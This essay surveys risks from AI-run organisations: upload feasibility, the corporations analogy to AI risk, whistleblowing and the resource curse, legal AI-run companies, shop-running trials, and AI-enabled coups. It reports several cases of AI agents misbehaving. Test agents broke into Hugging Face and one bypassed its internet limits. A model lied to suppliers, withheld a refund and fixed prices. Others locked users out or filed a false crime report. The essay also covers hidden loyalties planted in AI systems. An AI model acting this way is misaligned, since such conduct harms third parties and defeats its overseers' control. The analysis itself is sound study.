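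In September, Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announced a better map, which covers a male fly's complete brain and nerve cord. It is the largest brain map so far, with about 166,000 neurons. The nerve cord carries signals to the muscles, so a model could in principle control a body through the fly's own wiring. Many videos presented as fly brains playing computer games soon appeared on social media. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, examined them and wrote that "we have not uploaded flies". The maker of the Beat Saber video said the system had learned one piece of music and couldn't play others. Most of the demonstrations whose code Mineault could find had no complete loop from the senses to movement, and he considers building one a research problem. A preprint from October, *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (2026), claims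 progress on this problem with a different map.

*CerebroSim* (2026) describes a supercomputer simulation on the scale of a human brain, with 100 trillion synapses. The simulation's wiring comes from a type of brain scan that shows the paths of large bundles of fibres but not individual connections, and its synapses never change. Computers can now run a network about as big as a human brain, but this simulation is not an upload of a person.

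Forecasts vary with what people count as success. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) describes a coarse model of a mouse brain as feasible within five years and puts a primate model on a ten-year horizon. Maximilian Schons, in Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, thinks researchers could map a whole mouse brain in about five years for $100 million. He expects the first human brain on a computer in the next few decades, and the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* gives the same forecast.

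Even then, the first uploads would be too expensive to copy freely. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* (2026), a memo whose author made many of the rough calculations with an AI model, estimates that one upload running at normal speed would need 10,000 to 40,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. That looks low by the memo's own figures, which put the data on a brain's synapses at 3 to 5 petabytes, enough to fill 37,500 to 62,500 chips of 80 gigabytes each. The memo expects the world to have about 40 million chips by the end of 2026, which could run a thousand uploads at 40,000 chips each if they did nothing else. If a chip cost $2 an hour to rent, an hour of the engineer's time would cost $80,000, and computing would have to become a thousand times cheaper to bring that down to $80.

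The memo's author expects AI that can do most human work to arrive well before human uploads, and Shulman didn't assume that uploads would come first. If AI does come first, AI systems would already be doing the jobs he gives to uploads. His argument would still be relevant, because much of it applies to any worker that its owner can copy, test and reset.

### What a map of the brain leaves out

Some philosophers doubt that mapping connections will ever produce a mind. Mandelbaum (2022), in *Everything and More*, points out that a connectome, the map of connections between neurons, leaves out serotonin, dopamine and other neuromodulators, which change how neurons behave. In the roundworm, these chemicals affect every neuron and synapse. A drug can make someone calm, excited or sleepy, probably without changing any connections, so two people with the same wiring could be in very different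 states of mind. The roundworm's connectome has existed since 1986, but Mandelbaum thinks researchers still have little idea what most of its connections do.

A believer in uploading can reply that the software should copy the chemistry too. Mandelbaum accepts that this might work, but says it removes uploading's main attraction, which was that engineers could copy a brain without understanding it in detail. Copying it molecule by molecule would be hopeless for a very long time. Zanichelli and colleagues are more optimistic, but they agree that nobody knows which details matter, and their minimum standard for an emulation includes neuromodulators and connections that change with experience.

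Mandelbaum's second argument concerns consciousness. According to some theories, a state is conscious because of the role it plays in a mind, and a computer could reproduce that role. On a rival theory, consciousness depends on the biological material itself. Mandelbaum claims only that this rival theory is still a serious possibility. If it is true, uploads would have no feelings. He doubts that anything without feelings could have desires, and without desires even a billion uploads would do nothing.

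The possibility that an upload would feel nothing is a problem for people who hope to live forever as software, but less of one for Shulman's argument. When the original engineer gets up to fix a fault, signals in her brain move her muscles. An upload that reproduced those signals accurately would send the same commands, whether or not it felt anything. If it just sat there, it would be missing something that affects behaviour, so it wouldn't be an upload in Shulman's sense.

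The point about chemistry is more troubling, because a flawed copy could still be useful. The memo on uploads and AI suggests that small errors in how an upload learns might resemble the effects of taking a drug for a long time. The engineer would still be recognisable, but her emotions and personality would have changed. A firm might put her to work because she designed bridges as well as ever, even though she no longer had the character for which it had chosen her.

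## Why corporations and states have not destroyed humanity

Large corporations have existed for centuries, and many have goals that harm people, yet humanity is still here. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) uses this as an objection to the standard argument that AI is an existential risk. It replaces "AI" with "corporation" in the argument, which then implies that corporations will very likely ruin the future. Hardly anyone believes that conclusion, and if it is false, the argument must have a gap somewhere.

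### The argument with a corporation in it

Grace's version of the AI argument has three premises: superhuman AI systems will probably have goals, those goals will probably lead to a future about as bad as an empty universe, and the systems will be able to take control. Many of the reasons supporting these premises apply about as well to corporations as to machines.

| Reason in the AI argument | With a corporation in it |
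| --- | --- |
| Systems that pursue goals are economically useful | Carries over. Owners want a company that seeks profit without step-by-step orders |
| Machine learning can produce goals that nobody intended | Doesn't carry over, though bankruptcy also favours a goal nobody chose |
| A system with inconsistent goals has a reason to make them consistent | Carries over, since departments that work against each other waste money |
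| Most goals give a reason to control resources | Carries over |
| A disastrous goal can be useful for a while | Carries over unchanged. Grace's example for AI is "maximize company revenue" |
| Nobody knows how to give the system exactly the goal they want | Carries over in part. Shareholders struggle with this too, but they can replace the managers |
| The system could destroy humanity quickly, through brilliant inventions or by improving itself | Mostly doesn't carry over |
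| The system could gain control gradually by gathering resources | Carries over in part. Big companies do gather resources, but not because they are far more intelligent than everyone else |

Grace admits that a couple of parts of the argument don't carry over to corporations, but she doesn't think it needs them. Many people who fear AI would say it does need the claim about superior ability, which is where Arbital and Miles found corporations weakest.

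She replies that corporations may be harmless enough because they consist of people, who can restrain them, or because they aren't smart or coherent enough, but that anyone who gives one of these explanations has to add it to the AI argument and show that it is true of corporations and false of AI. This is fairly easy for intelligence, because the argument is already about superhuman systems, but harder for the other explanations.

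One possible explanation is that corporations are not fully coherent. Grace contrasts a utility maximiser, which always does whatever best satisfies a single set of preferences, with a "pseudo-agent", which pushes towards a goal without taking every opportunity to reach it. An ordinary thermostat is a simple pseudo-agent. A thermostat that built a mining empire to pay for keeping a room at 68 degrees would be much closer to a maximiser. Walmart tries hard to make money, but it doesn't look for ways to manipulate everybody's brain. Grace can imagine developers deliberately building AI systems that run Walmart in the same limited way. If incoherence protects people from corporations, it might also protect them from AI.

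Unlike other restraints on a corporation, those that come from its people would disappear if the people were removed. How much protection would be lost depends on how well those restraints work now.

### Employees who refuse or report

Frauds that someone exposed are easier to study than those that never happened because a bookkeeper refused to take part, which nobody counts. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004 and used news coverage to identify who first exposed each one. Employees did so in 17% of cases, auditors in 10% and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, in 7%. Shareholders did so in only 3%, even though their money was at stake.

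The employees often suffered for speaking up. They stayed anonymous in 45% of their cases. Among those who gave their names, 82% said they had lost their jobs, quit under pressure or had their duties significantly changed. That percentage is based on only about 20 people, but many of them told reporters they wouldn't do it again.

Money made a big difference. Under American law, someone who reports a fraud against the government can receive 15% to 30% of what the government recovers. In health care, where the government pays many of the bills, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. Those who won such cases received $46.7 million on average. By contrast, Dyck and colleagues found no evidence that the job protection Congress gave to whistleblowers in 2002 had any effect. It seems that a company can keep most people quiet by punishing those who report fraud,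 unless somebody else rewards them for it.

These figures cover only the frauds that came out. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, estimated how many stayed hidden, using the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen. Andersen had audited Enron, and about a fifth of large American public companies were its clients when the Enron scandal broke in 2001. New auditors, journalists and investors then examined those companies with unusual care. Suppose they found old frauds at 9 in every 100 former Andersen clients, while ordinary scrutiny found them at 3 in every 100 other companies. If both groups had cheated equally often, ordinary scrutiny would catch at most a third of frauds, since even a careful search can miss some.

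With the real data, the best estimate was also a third, with a 95% confidence interval from 24% to 45%. That estimate implies that about one large public company in ten commits securities fraud in an average year. The frauds are alleged, because the companies settle before a court decides. The estimate of a third would be too low if Andersen's clients had been more dishonest than other companies from the start, though earlier research found no sign of that.

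Together, the two studies suggest that employees publicly expose about 6% of corporate frauds (17% of the third that are detected). This estimate is rough because the studies used different samples. Some journalists and regulators must have had secret tips from staff, so the true share is probably higher, but exposure by employees is still a weak restraint on corporations.

Corporations' need for human cooperation is probably a stronger safeguard against deliberate mass murder, which they rarely plan, than against the harm they usually do. That harm is more like fraud, in that it builds up slowly, each person sees only part of it, and those who notice have a reason to keep quiet because they need their salaries.

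### Short lives

If most companies die young, few will have time to become very powerful. In *The mortality of companies*, Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues (2015) studied more than 25,000 publicly traded North American companies from 1950 to 2009 and found that about half of any group disappeared within about ten years. At that rate, only one in a thousand would last a century.

Companies' risk of disappearing was about the same in every industry and at every age, so on average they don't become less likely to disappear as they gain money and experience.

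However, a company "dies" in this study when it stops reporting its sales, and the most common cause, at 45%, is a merger or takeover. Takeovers make the buyer bigger, so they are no reason to worry less about corporate power. Bankruptcy accounts for 4.5% of deaths and liquidation for 3.5%. If only these two counted, the half-life would be about 125 years. Another 28% of deaths are labelled "other", and if all of those were failures too, the half-life would be about 28 years.

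The companies to worry about are the outliers. The East India Company lasted 274 years. If every company had a half-life of ten years, the chance of one lasting that long would be about one in 180 million.

### Rivals and governments

A company that becomes dangerous also faces competitors and a government with an army. Competitors are not a very dependable check. They can take customers from a company that behaves badly, but they may copy the bad behaviour if it is profitable.

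Governments do better, at least when a scandal forces them to act. After Enron, new auditing standards came into force, and the share of exposed frauds that auditors uncovered rose from 6% to 24%, while the SEC's share rose from 5% to 10%. The higher shares don't prove that anyone was catching more fraud overall, but auditors had clearly started to look harder.

Governments also decide what companies may own. *Governments pose larger risks than corporations*, a reply to Grace, points out that no government would let a company keep its own nuclear weapons, and suggests that some companies might well keep them if they could. If so, corporations owe part of their good record to control by stronger governments, and that record is poor evidence about how a system without such control would behave. Even having a government above it doesn't always stop a company from doing great harm, as the East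 India Company did in Bengal.

### What oil shows about dependence on people

If Kulveit and colleagues are right about dependence on people, a state that needs its people less should treat them worse. Oil provides a test, because a ruler who can sell oil needs fewer taxpayers. Political scientists call the damage oil may do to democracy a "resource curse", and have argued for years about whether it exists.

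Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, found no tendency for oil to keep dictators in power. They suspected that earlier studies had confused the effects of oil with other differences between countries, so they used data going back to 1800 to compare each country with itself over time. They concluded that 45 of the 53 countries that relied on natural resources had benefited or been unaffected.

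Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and found that the answer depends on the period. Until the 1970s, a handful of foreign companies took most of the profit from developing countries' oil. Then governments nationalised the industry or forced the companies to accept worse terms. From 1940 to 1980, dictatorships with and without much oil became democracies at almost the same rate. After 1980, dictatorships without much oil became democracies at more than twice the rate of those with it. Andersen and Ross also object to the count of 45 countries because it has no comparison group. Many oil states did become somewhat more democratic, but states without oil moved much further toward democracy in the same period.

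The theory of dependence predicts this timing. Oil frees a ruler from depending on taxpayers only once he receives the revenue, not while the oil is in the ground or the money is in a foreign company's accounts.

It should then help if the oil runs out. *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (Andersen, Hamang and Ross, 2022) covers 36 countries where production had peaked and then fallen for at least ten years. Ten years after the peak, 33 of them were more democratic than before. After 15 years, their scores on a 0-to-1 democracy index had risen by about 0.09 relative to the general trend among these countries. Protests and competitive elections increased within a few years. Government torture and killings stayed level for about ten years, then fell sharply. But the countries remained much less democratic than those that had never produced oil.

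This is good evidence that oil money matters, but weaker evidence about why. A ruler who runs short of money may start listening to people because he wants their taxes, or he may lose control because he can no longer pay the army. Andersen and colleagues think oil money both keeps taxes low and buys soldiers' loyalty, so their results can't separate the two explanations.

The evidence on violence has the same problem. *A political economy of human rights* argues that a government loses less by repressing its citizens if it doesn't need their money. But *Oil discoveries, civil war, and preventive state repression* finds that governments become more violent after oil is discovered but before they first have access to it. They don't have the oil money yet, so it can't have freed them from relying on taxpayers. The paper's explanation is that rebels see a chance to act before the government gets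 rich, so the government attacks them first.

Oil's effect also varies from place to place. Ahmadov (2013), in *Oil, Democracy, and Context*, combined the results of many studies and found that oil goes with less democracy worldwide, but that the link varies a good deal between regions and with a country's institutions. Swenson and Schmoll, in *Ballots over Barrels*, conclude that Guyana's enormous oil finds have not transformed its politics in the way the theory predicts. But Guyana only began pumping oil in 2019, and a resource curse might take longer to appear.

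A government's dependence on taxpayers probably gives people some say in how they are governed, especially where institutions are weak. It's much less clear that this dependence keeps them alive. Most oil-rich governments haven't tried to get rid of citizens whose taxes they don't need, and several pay them generously. But even the richest of these states still need soldiers, police and officials, so their behavior isn't evidence of what a government would do if it needed nobody.

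### The AI laboratories in 2026

In 2026 two leading AI companies stopped some of their own work. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible. According to Axios and OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, that it had halted outside cyber-security evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

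In September, an OpenAI agent bypassed the limits on its internet access during training. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI then paused other training and tool use for its most capable models. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI would resume training only when it was confident it had better safeguards.

So a company under heavy competitive pressure can stop, at least for a while. It's less clear that its employees can make it stop. Industry employees wrote a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, but the pauses came after security incidents and might have happened without it. A letter also leaves the decision with the managers, unless its signatories are prepared to stop work or leave.

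Anthropic's change to its safety policy in February is more discouraging. The company had promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, whatever its competitors did. Semafor reported that the new version dropped this promise, and that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Critch's imaginary company boards reasoned in much the same way, since each would have liked to slow down if the others did.

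Anthropic still paused some work that summer, so the February change didn't mean it would never stop. But pausing part of the work for a few weeks sets a laboratory back much less than stopping for a year while competitors catch up. The pauses show that laboratories will accept a small setback after an embarrassing accident, but the February change suggests that at least one of them wouldn't accept a large one alone.

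### When the restraints on states fail

States are a harder case for Grace's argument than corporations are, because they have armies, answer to no higher authority, and have a far worse record of harm.

Between 1.5 and 2 million of Cambodia's roughly 8 million people died from execution, hunger, overwork and disease under the Khmer Rouge, which ruled from 1975 to 1979. The government had no oil income and depended almost completely on the people it was killing, because they grew the rice, but this did not stop it. Members who might have objected did not stop it either, because the leaders had thousands of their own officials and soldiers tortured and killed on suspicion of treason. Vietnam, a rival state, ended the killing by invading.

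In China, the famine that followed the Great Leap Forward of 1958 killed at least 15 million people, and some estimates are three times as high. The state needed its peasants, and its leaders hadn't set out to starve them. But local officials reported grain that didn't exist because they could lose their careers or worse for telling the truth, and the government took grain on the basis of those reports. An American accountant who stays silent about a fraud is under a much milder form of the same pressure. No foreign army intervened, and the famine ended after the leadership abandoned the policies that had caused it.

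Rulers' dependence on people in general also does not protect a particular group that they have decided to do without. Nazi Germany murdered about six million Jews, including skilled workers its factories needed during a war it was losing.

Foreign armies overthrew the Khmer Rouge in Cambodia and the Nazis in Germany, which people inside those countries had been unable to do. This is a reason to worry about a singleton, a single power controlling the whole world, because there would be no outsiders to overthrow it. *Governments pose larger risks than corporations* notes that no government has ever ruled everybody or lasted forever, but says it is plausible, though not probable, that new technology could change both.

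Governments have also built weapons that could kill on a far larger scale, and at times they have apparently come close to using them. Two rival states have had nuclear weapons since 1949. If the chance of nuclear war had been 1% a year, the chance of avoiding one for the 77 years since then would have been about 46%. At 3% a year, it would have been about 10%. The absence of nuclear war is therefore some evidence against a risk as high as 3%, but it is compatible with 1%, which would make a nuclear war more likely than not within the next 70 years. Such a war probably wouldn't kill everyone, but no one could be around to observe a history in which humanity had gone extinct.

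Grace's objection works only if the conclusion about organisations is clearly false. "Corporations will very likely ruin the future" looks false. But the weaker conclusion that some states will pursue terrible goals, and that millions of people will die before anyone can stop them, is true.

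## Whether a company can run without people

Employees restrain a company only weakly, but a company without employees would lack even that restraint. To exist, it would need the legal power to own property and make contracts, which American law may already provide, and software good enough to keep it in business.

### A company with no members

A limited liability company (LLC) is a common American form of business. Its owners, called members, normally don't have to pay its debts, and a private contract called the operating agreement sets out how it makes decisions. Bayern's *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (2019) explains how to leave such a company under the control of software, with no owner. The software might, for example, rent out storage space online.

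1. A founder registers an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. She has the company adopt an operating agreement under which it does whatever the software decides.
3. She transfers the computers, and any rights in the software, to the company.
4. She leaves the company, which now has no members.

The software controls a company, which is a person in law, although the software itself still isn't. Through the company it can buy a building, sign a contract or sue a customer. The software doesn't have to be clever, but it needs a way to hire a lawyer, because a company that ignores a lawsuit loses by default. The founder could arrange for a lawyer before she leaves.

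Matt Scherer, who writes about AI and law, thinks courts would not accept the fourth step. New York's statute defines an LLC as an organisation of "one or more persons", so in his view a company stops being an LLC when the last person leaves. Bayern replies that the definition applies "unless the context otherwise requires", and that the same statute lets an LLC survive without members in some circumstances. A model statute that several states have copied dissolves a company after 90 days without members, but Bayern reads this as a default rule that the operating agreement can change. Virginia sets no time limit. Even a dissolved company still exists while somebody winds up its affairs, which can take years.

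If a court insisted on members, the founder could set up two LLCs and make each the only member of the other. Or she could keep human members but make them powerless. In Bayern's example, she pays 1,000 strangers a small sum to join and requires 990 of them to agree to any change. She then pays 20 of them to always vote no, although 11 would be enough to block a change. She could also lie about who the members are, since operating agreements are private. Lying proves less than the other methods, because people can break any law in secret, and a bank may ask questions before it lends to a company whose owners it can't find.

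Bayern also doubts that a judge would see any reason to intervene. He imagines that a robot's LLC buys a house for $350,000, and that the neighbours find out eight months later, when the house is worth $390,000. He asks whether the seller would get the house back and keep the money too if the court dissolved the company. That's a good question about past transactions, but a court could stop the company from making new ones without reversing the old ones. And the first case to reach a judge might involve a company that had hurt someone, which would give the judge a much better reason to intervene.

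### Who could stop it

The law professor Lynn LoPucki wrote in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) that the survival of the human race may depend on rejecting the premises of Bayern's idea. An algorithmic entity is a legal entity that an algorithm controls. *Beware of the billion-dollar business with zero employees* (Davis, 2026) quotes LoPucki's list of the rights an algorithm could use through such an entity, including privacy, free speech, legal representation and spending money on political campaigns. LoPucki also imagined an anonymous company that matched assassins with customers and laundered its fees through layers of other companies.

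LoPucki thought it "virtually impossible" for any government to regulate such entities, because American states compete to register companies and a company can easily move. EastMojo's *How would laws apply to AI* (2023) explains that one permissive state might be enough. Courts in other states judge how a company governs itself by the law of the state where it is registered.

But that rule covers little beyond internal governance. A court in California might have to accept that a company has no members, but it could still seize the company's bank account if the company broke Californian law. Congress could also override the states. LoPucki's fear is more convincing if the software can move to computers that no court can reach, though it could do that without a company too. A company would mainly make it easier for the software to earn money and pay for those computers, and those transactions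 would leave a trail for investigators to follow.

Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, worries more about the people behind the software. If a self-driving car were a legal person, its manufacturer could tell an injured pedestrian to sue the car, which owns nothing. He rejects the comparison with corporations because their decisions trace back to people, and he notes that software already makes contracts for people and companies without being a legal person. His objection is the most practical of these because it applies even to fairly simple software and requires only a manufacturer that wants to avoid paying damages.

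### Giving AI something to lose

One answer to Chesterman is to give the artificial person something to own. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) propose a new legal entity, the "algorithmic corporation" or A-corp, which people would own and AI systems would run.

Arbel and colleagues want a way to identify who or what is responsible when AI systems cause harm. Suppose a man asks an AI assistant to speed up his home internet. It starts 17 copies of itself, which consult AI systems from several other companies. Three months later, the FBI tells him that his network has been illegally using a defence contractor's network. Some of the programs involved no longer exist, and the rest say they followed his instructions. Courts need to know which person is responsible, but if nobody could reasonably have prevented the crime, punishing a person won't deter the next one. Arbel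 and colleagues therefore also want the law to be able to penalise the AI systems, which requires knowing which of them share the same goals.

An A-corp would appear in a public registry with the names of its owners. It could hold property, make contracts and go to court. The owners would give a secret digital key to an AI manager, which could issue limited permissions to other AI systems, such as permission to spend up to $100. Anything done with the key or one of these permissions would count as the A-corp's own act, so it couldn't blame a rogue subordinate. Arbel and colleagues think registration should eventually be compulsory for AI agents that deal with the public, and that businesses should have to check that these agents are registered, as banks check their customers.

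Their argument that this would make AI answerable goes as follows.

1. Whatever an AI agent's goal is, it needs resources to achieve it, above all computing power.
2. AI agents would hold those resources through A-corps.
3. If an A-corp injured someone or broke a contract, a court could take some of its assets, which would leave less for its managers' goals.
4. The managers would therefore have a reason to obey the law, and to share control only with AI systems whose goals matched their own. A-corps that trusted the wrong systems would run out of money and computing power.

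None of this requires AI to feel fear or care about the law. Instrumental convergence helps people here, because although AI's need for resources might make it dangerous, that need also gives courts something to take away.

The threat is limited, though, because a court can't take more than the A-corp has. Suppose an A-corp owns $1 million and is considering a fraud that would help its goal as much as an extra $300,000 would. If there's a 20% chance that a court will find out and take everything, the expected loss is $200,000, so the fraud is worth it. At 40%, the expected loss is $400,000, which is more than the fraud would gain. These figures are the same whether the victims lose $1 million or $50 million. The A-corp's owners would normally have limited liability, although Arbel and colleagues would consider changing that if experience showed a need.

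Owners could also weaken the incentive by taking the profits. An AI that expected to keep nothing would have little reason to fear a fine, unless its goal was to make money for the owner. Arbel and colleagues admit that an owner might withdraw all the assets, but suggest that owners may prefer to let a successful AI spend some of the money on its own goals, as a kind of salary.

The fourth step has another problem. Competition would favour A-corps whose managers all share a goal, but that goal might not be good for people. Ordinary corporations may be fairly safe partly because their members disagree and obstruct each other, which would happen less in a successful A-corp.

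Arbel and colleagues consider two larger dangers. The first is that a misaligned A-corp might behave well until it was rich enough to stop obeying. Arbel and colleagues reply that an AI with a legal way to get richer has less to gain from rebellion, and that other A-corps would want to protect the legal order they trade in. The second is that A-corps might end up owning most of the economy. Their reply is that governments could tax A-corps and people could still vote. This assumes governments would keep serving citizens whose work they no longer needed, which Kulveit and colleagues give reasons to doubt.

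### What legislatures have done

Delaware has gone furthest towards allowing companies run by AI, and its company law matters more than most states' because 68% of the Fortune 500 were registered there in 2022. In July 2026 its secretary of state, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, and John Nay, head of the software company Norm AI, announced a draft law for an "Artificial Intelligence Company". The legislature is expected to take it up in January 2027, according to Fasken's *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026).

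An AI agent would manage the company, which would need no directors, executives or employees. It could do any lawful business except banking. Unlike Bayern's LLC, it would always have a member, either a person or another company. According to WHYY's *‘Not putting brakes on’*, the member would have to give the company enough capital, and would be liable for its debts only if they failed to do so or used the company for fraud or other lawbreaking. The AI would keep a log of its activities. The scheme would start as a 30-month experiment, and a committee of state officials would decide who could take part. The news site Arab48 reports that the authorities could suspend a company or ask a court to dissolve it.

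Critics mostly share Chesterman's worry. TechRadar's *This US state wants to let AI set up and run* quotes the law professor Andrew Baker, who expects "an overly generous liability shield". James Comer, chair of the US House oversight committee, wrote to Delaware's governor that the plan could protect powerful AI companies and their investors, and raised the possibility of federal legislation. Patibanda-Sanchez says the aim is to define who is liable. The draft does that, but the liable company may have very little money to compensate an injured customer. Customers' protection therefore depends heavily on how much capital these companies are required to hold.

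Argentina's president, Javier Milei, has proposed "non-human corporations". The bill requires a human administrator to oversee each one, according to The News International's *Argentina to become world's first country to introduce 'AI-Automated' company*. Wyoming and Tennessee already recognise organisations that govern themselves through a "consensus algorithm", but these usually have human members who vote.

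By contrast, Idaho, North Dakota and Utah have passed laws that deny legal personhood to AI, along with animals and natural features such as rivers. These laws probably wouldn't stop Bayern's method, because the legal person there is the LLC, not the software. The European Parliament suggested in 2017 that the most advanced robots might one day become "electronic persons", but this was only a recommendation.

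### Shops run by AI

A right to run a company is of little use to software that loses money. In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI in business, let a version of Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Claude, under the name Claudius, chose the stock, set prices and talked to customers, while Andon Labs staff filled the shelves. The shop started with about $1,000 and ended with less than $800.

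Claudius found suppliers for unusual requests, but it was bad at making a profit. When a customer offered $100 for a pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online, it said only that it would keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid and gave discounts to Anthropic's employees, who made up nearly all of its customers. It once claimed that it would deliver orders in person, wearing a blazer and a tie.

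In a second phase that Anthropic described in December 2025, newer models did much better, and weeks with a loss became rare. Claudius now had better tools and an AI boss called Seymour Cash, which helped less than Anthropic had hoped because it approved most requests for lenient treatment of customers. Fixed procedures, such as checking costs before quoting a price, helped more. People still did the physical work and sometimes had to catch the AIs' mistakes. When an employee proposed a contract to buy onions at a price fixed in advance, both AI managers were keen until somebody pointed out that American law has banned trading in onion futures since 1958.

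The Wall Street Journal tried a similar machine in its newsroom that year. Its journalists set out to trick the machine and talked it into giving away merchandise, including a PlayStation, and it lost hundreds of dollars. A business that deals with strangers has to expect some of them to try to trick it.

Andon Labs also runs Vending-Bench, a simulated vending business that requires no physical work. In the first version, in early 2025, each model started with $500. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with about $2,200 on average, while the one person who tried it finished with $844. But the models' results varied widely, and some runs never recovered after a model misread a delivery date. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 turned $500 into about $8,000 on average in a later version that lasted a simulated year. It had been told to do whatever it took to maximise its balance, and it lied to suppliers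 and promised a customer a refund that it decided not to pay. In a version with several competing machines, it also organised price-fixing.

These trials suggest that by early 2026 AI could already manage a very small business tolerably well, at least when the customers were simulated or friendly. They are much weaker evidence about whether it could run a factory or survive a lawsuit. Because the models improved rapidly, their early failures are also a poor guide to what later models can do.

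Physical work may be less of an obstacle than it seems, because software can hire people. Davis reports that the delivery company DoorDash has 23,700 employees and eight million drivers who aren't employees. Apps already use algorithms to manage such workers, and some American nurses bid against each other for hospital shifts. An AI-run company could get parcels delivered and shelves filled in the same way. It would still depend on people, but a driver who refused a job would be easy to replace, and most drivers would see too little of the business to know if it was doing something wrong.

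### How much of a large company AI directs

Anthropic publishes an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads". In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company put the share at 26% in August, up from less than 1% in February.

That is a large change for six months, but it doesn't measure how many people the company could do without. Humans still supervise the work that Claude leads. The figure covers research and development but not work such as legal affairs, sales and negotiations with governments. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and it has an obvious interest in how capable they appear.

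If the figure is roughly right, Anthropic is a hybrid organisation in which people decide what to work on and AI increasingly decides how to do it. The supervisors could still stop a project, but it is less certain that they would notice a reason to, because each of them has more work to check as the AI's share grows. The early part of Critch's production web story, in which managers accept software's advice because it works, no longer seems far-fetched.

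### Would AI staff refuse?

Human employees sometimes refuse to take part in wrongdoing, and a few report it. AI systems might do the same. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 describes tests in which the model sometimes locked users out of computer systems or emailed journalists and the police when it found evidence of serious wrongdoing. It did this when it had the necessary access and its instructions encouraged it to take the initiative. An AI might even be more willing than a human employee to refuse or report, because it has no salary to lose.

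The model might also report a crime that never happened. In one run of Vending-Bench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet decided that its business had closed, noticed that it was still paying a $2 daily fee, and tried to report this to the FBI as a cybercrime. False reports like this would give a company a legitimate reason to choose a model that never reports crimes.

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is the best-known case of a large group of AI agents doing something their developer had not authorised. According to an account published in August by METR, which evaluates AI systems, OpenAI was testing about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unapproved message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they mainly wanted to understand how the test would score them, not to steal the answers.

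About 500 agents did not take part, but they did not necessarily all refuse. Some may have been busy with something else or never read the relevant messages. Some may also have objected on the board without stopping the others. An agent could have helped Hugging Face by warning a human, but no such warning seems to have worked. The attack lasted three days, and OpenAI took another week to find that its own agents were probably responsible.

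A staff of AI systems could also be less varied than a human one. Suppose each of 100 employees knows about a fraud and has a 2% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one reports it is 87% if they decide independently, but only 2% if they are copies of one model that all decide the same way. Real colleagues influence each other and real copies don't always agree, so the true difference is probably smaller. But the owner of an AI-run company can test models before putting one in charge, and choose one that won't report fraud.

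The log that Delaware's draft requires could partly replace whistleblowers, since it might record decisions a human manager would never write down. But someone outside the company would have to read it, and an AI-run company may have no employee who would think to show it to them.

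## Whether an army can act without its soldiers' consent

If an army escapes its government's control, there may be nobody in the country strong enough to stop it, whereas a company that escaped its owners' control would still face the police and the courts. An army escapes in this way when its officers stage a coup. A loyal army can also start a war that nobody chose, if its officers are following procedures that leave no time for a decision.

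### Why coups need soldiers

A coup starts with a few plotters, who need thousands of soldiers to obey them or at least stay in their barracks. The political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted 457 coup attempts between 1950 and 2010, and about half succeeded. Naunihal Singh, another political scientist, argues that soldiers caught up in a coup mostly want to avoid fighting each other, so they join whichever side they expect to win. This is why plotters often seize the broadcasting station and announce that they have already won.

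On 19 August 1991, a committee that included the Soviet defence minister and the head of the KGB announced that Mikhail Gorbachev was too ill to govern, and sent tanks into Moscow. Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic, defied the committee from the Russian parliament building, and large crowds gathered to protect it. The plotters planned to storm the building on the second night. Officers of Alpha, the KGB commando unit that would have led the assault, refused to take part, and senior air force and airborne commanders were also unwilling. Accounts differ on whether anyone gave a final order to attack. By the next morning the plotters had no unit they could rely on, and the defence minister withdrew the tanks.

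Opposition within the navy and the national police did not stop the coup in Chile on 11 September 1973. The heads of both services stayed loyal to President Salvador Allende, but the plotters cut the navy chief's telephone lines, and officers who had joined the plot took command. A month earlier, the navy had arrested sailors who opposed the plans for a coup. Allende died that day, and Augusto Pinochet, the head of the army, ruled as dictator until 1990.

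In Moscow, the units that the plotters needed refused to act while it was still unclear who would win. In Chile, the plotters replaced the loyal commanders before most soldiers knew there was anything to refuse. Soldiers can therefore stop a coup by withholding their consent, but plotters can prevent this if they replace objectors quickly enough.

### Coups with AI forces

Tom Davidson doubts that humanity as a whole would lose power gradually, but he takes the danger of a few people seizing it very seriously. In a 2025 paper, he, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued that AI could free plotters from needing other people's cooperation, and described several ways it could make coups easier. AXRP's interview about the paper, *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), begins with how people stage coups without AI.

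- A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey him personally. He might do this quite openly.
- Someone could build a hidden loyalty into AI systems that appear to serve the state. A senior person at an AI company might do it, and the systems could pass the loyalty on to any successors they helped to design.
- A handful of people could have sole use of the most capable AI, perhaps because they run the company or government project that built it. It could help them plan a coup, break into military computers or design new weapons.

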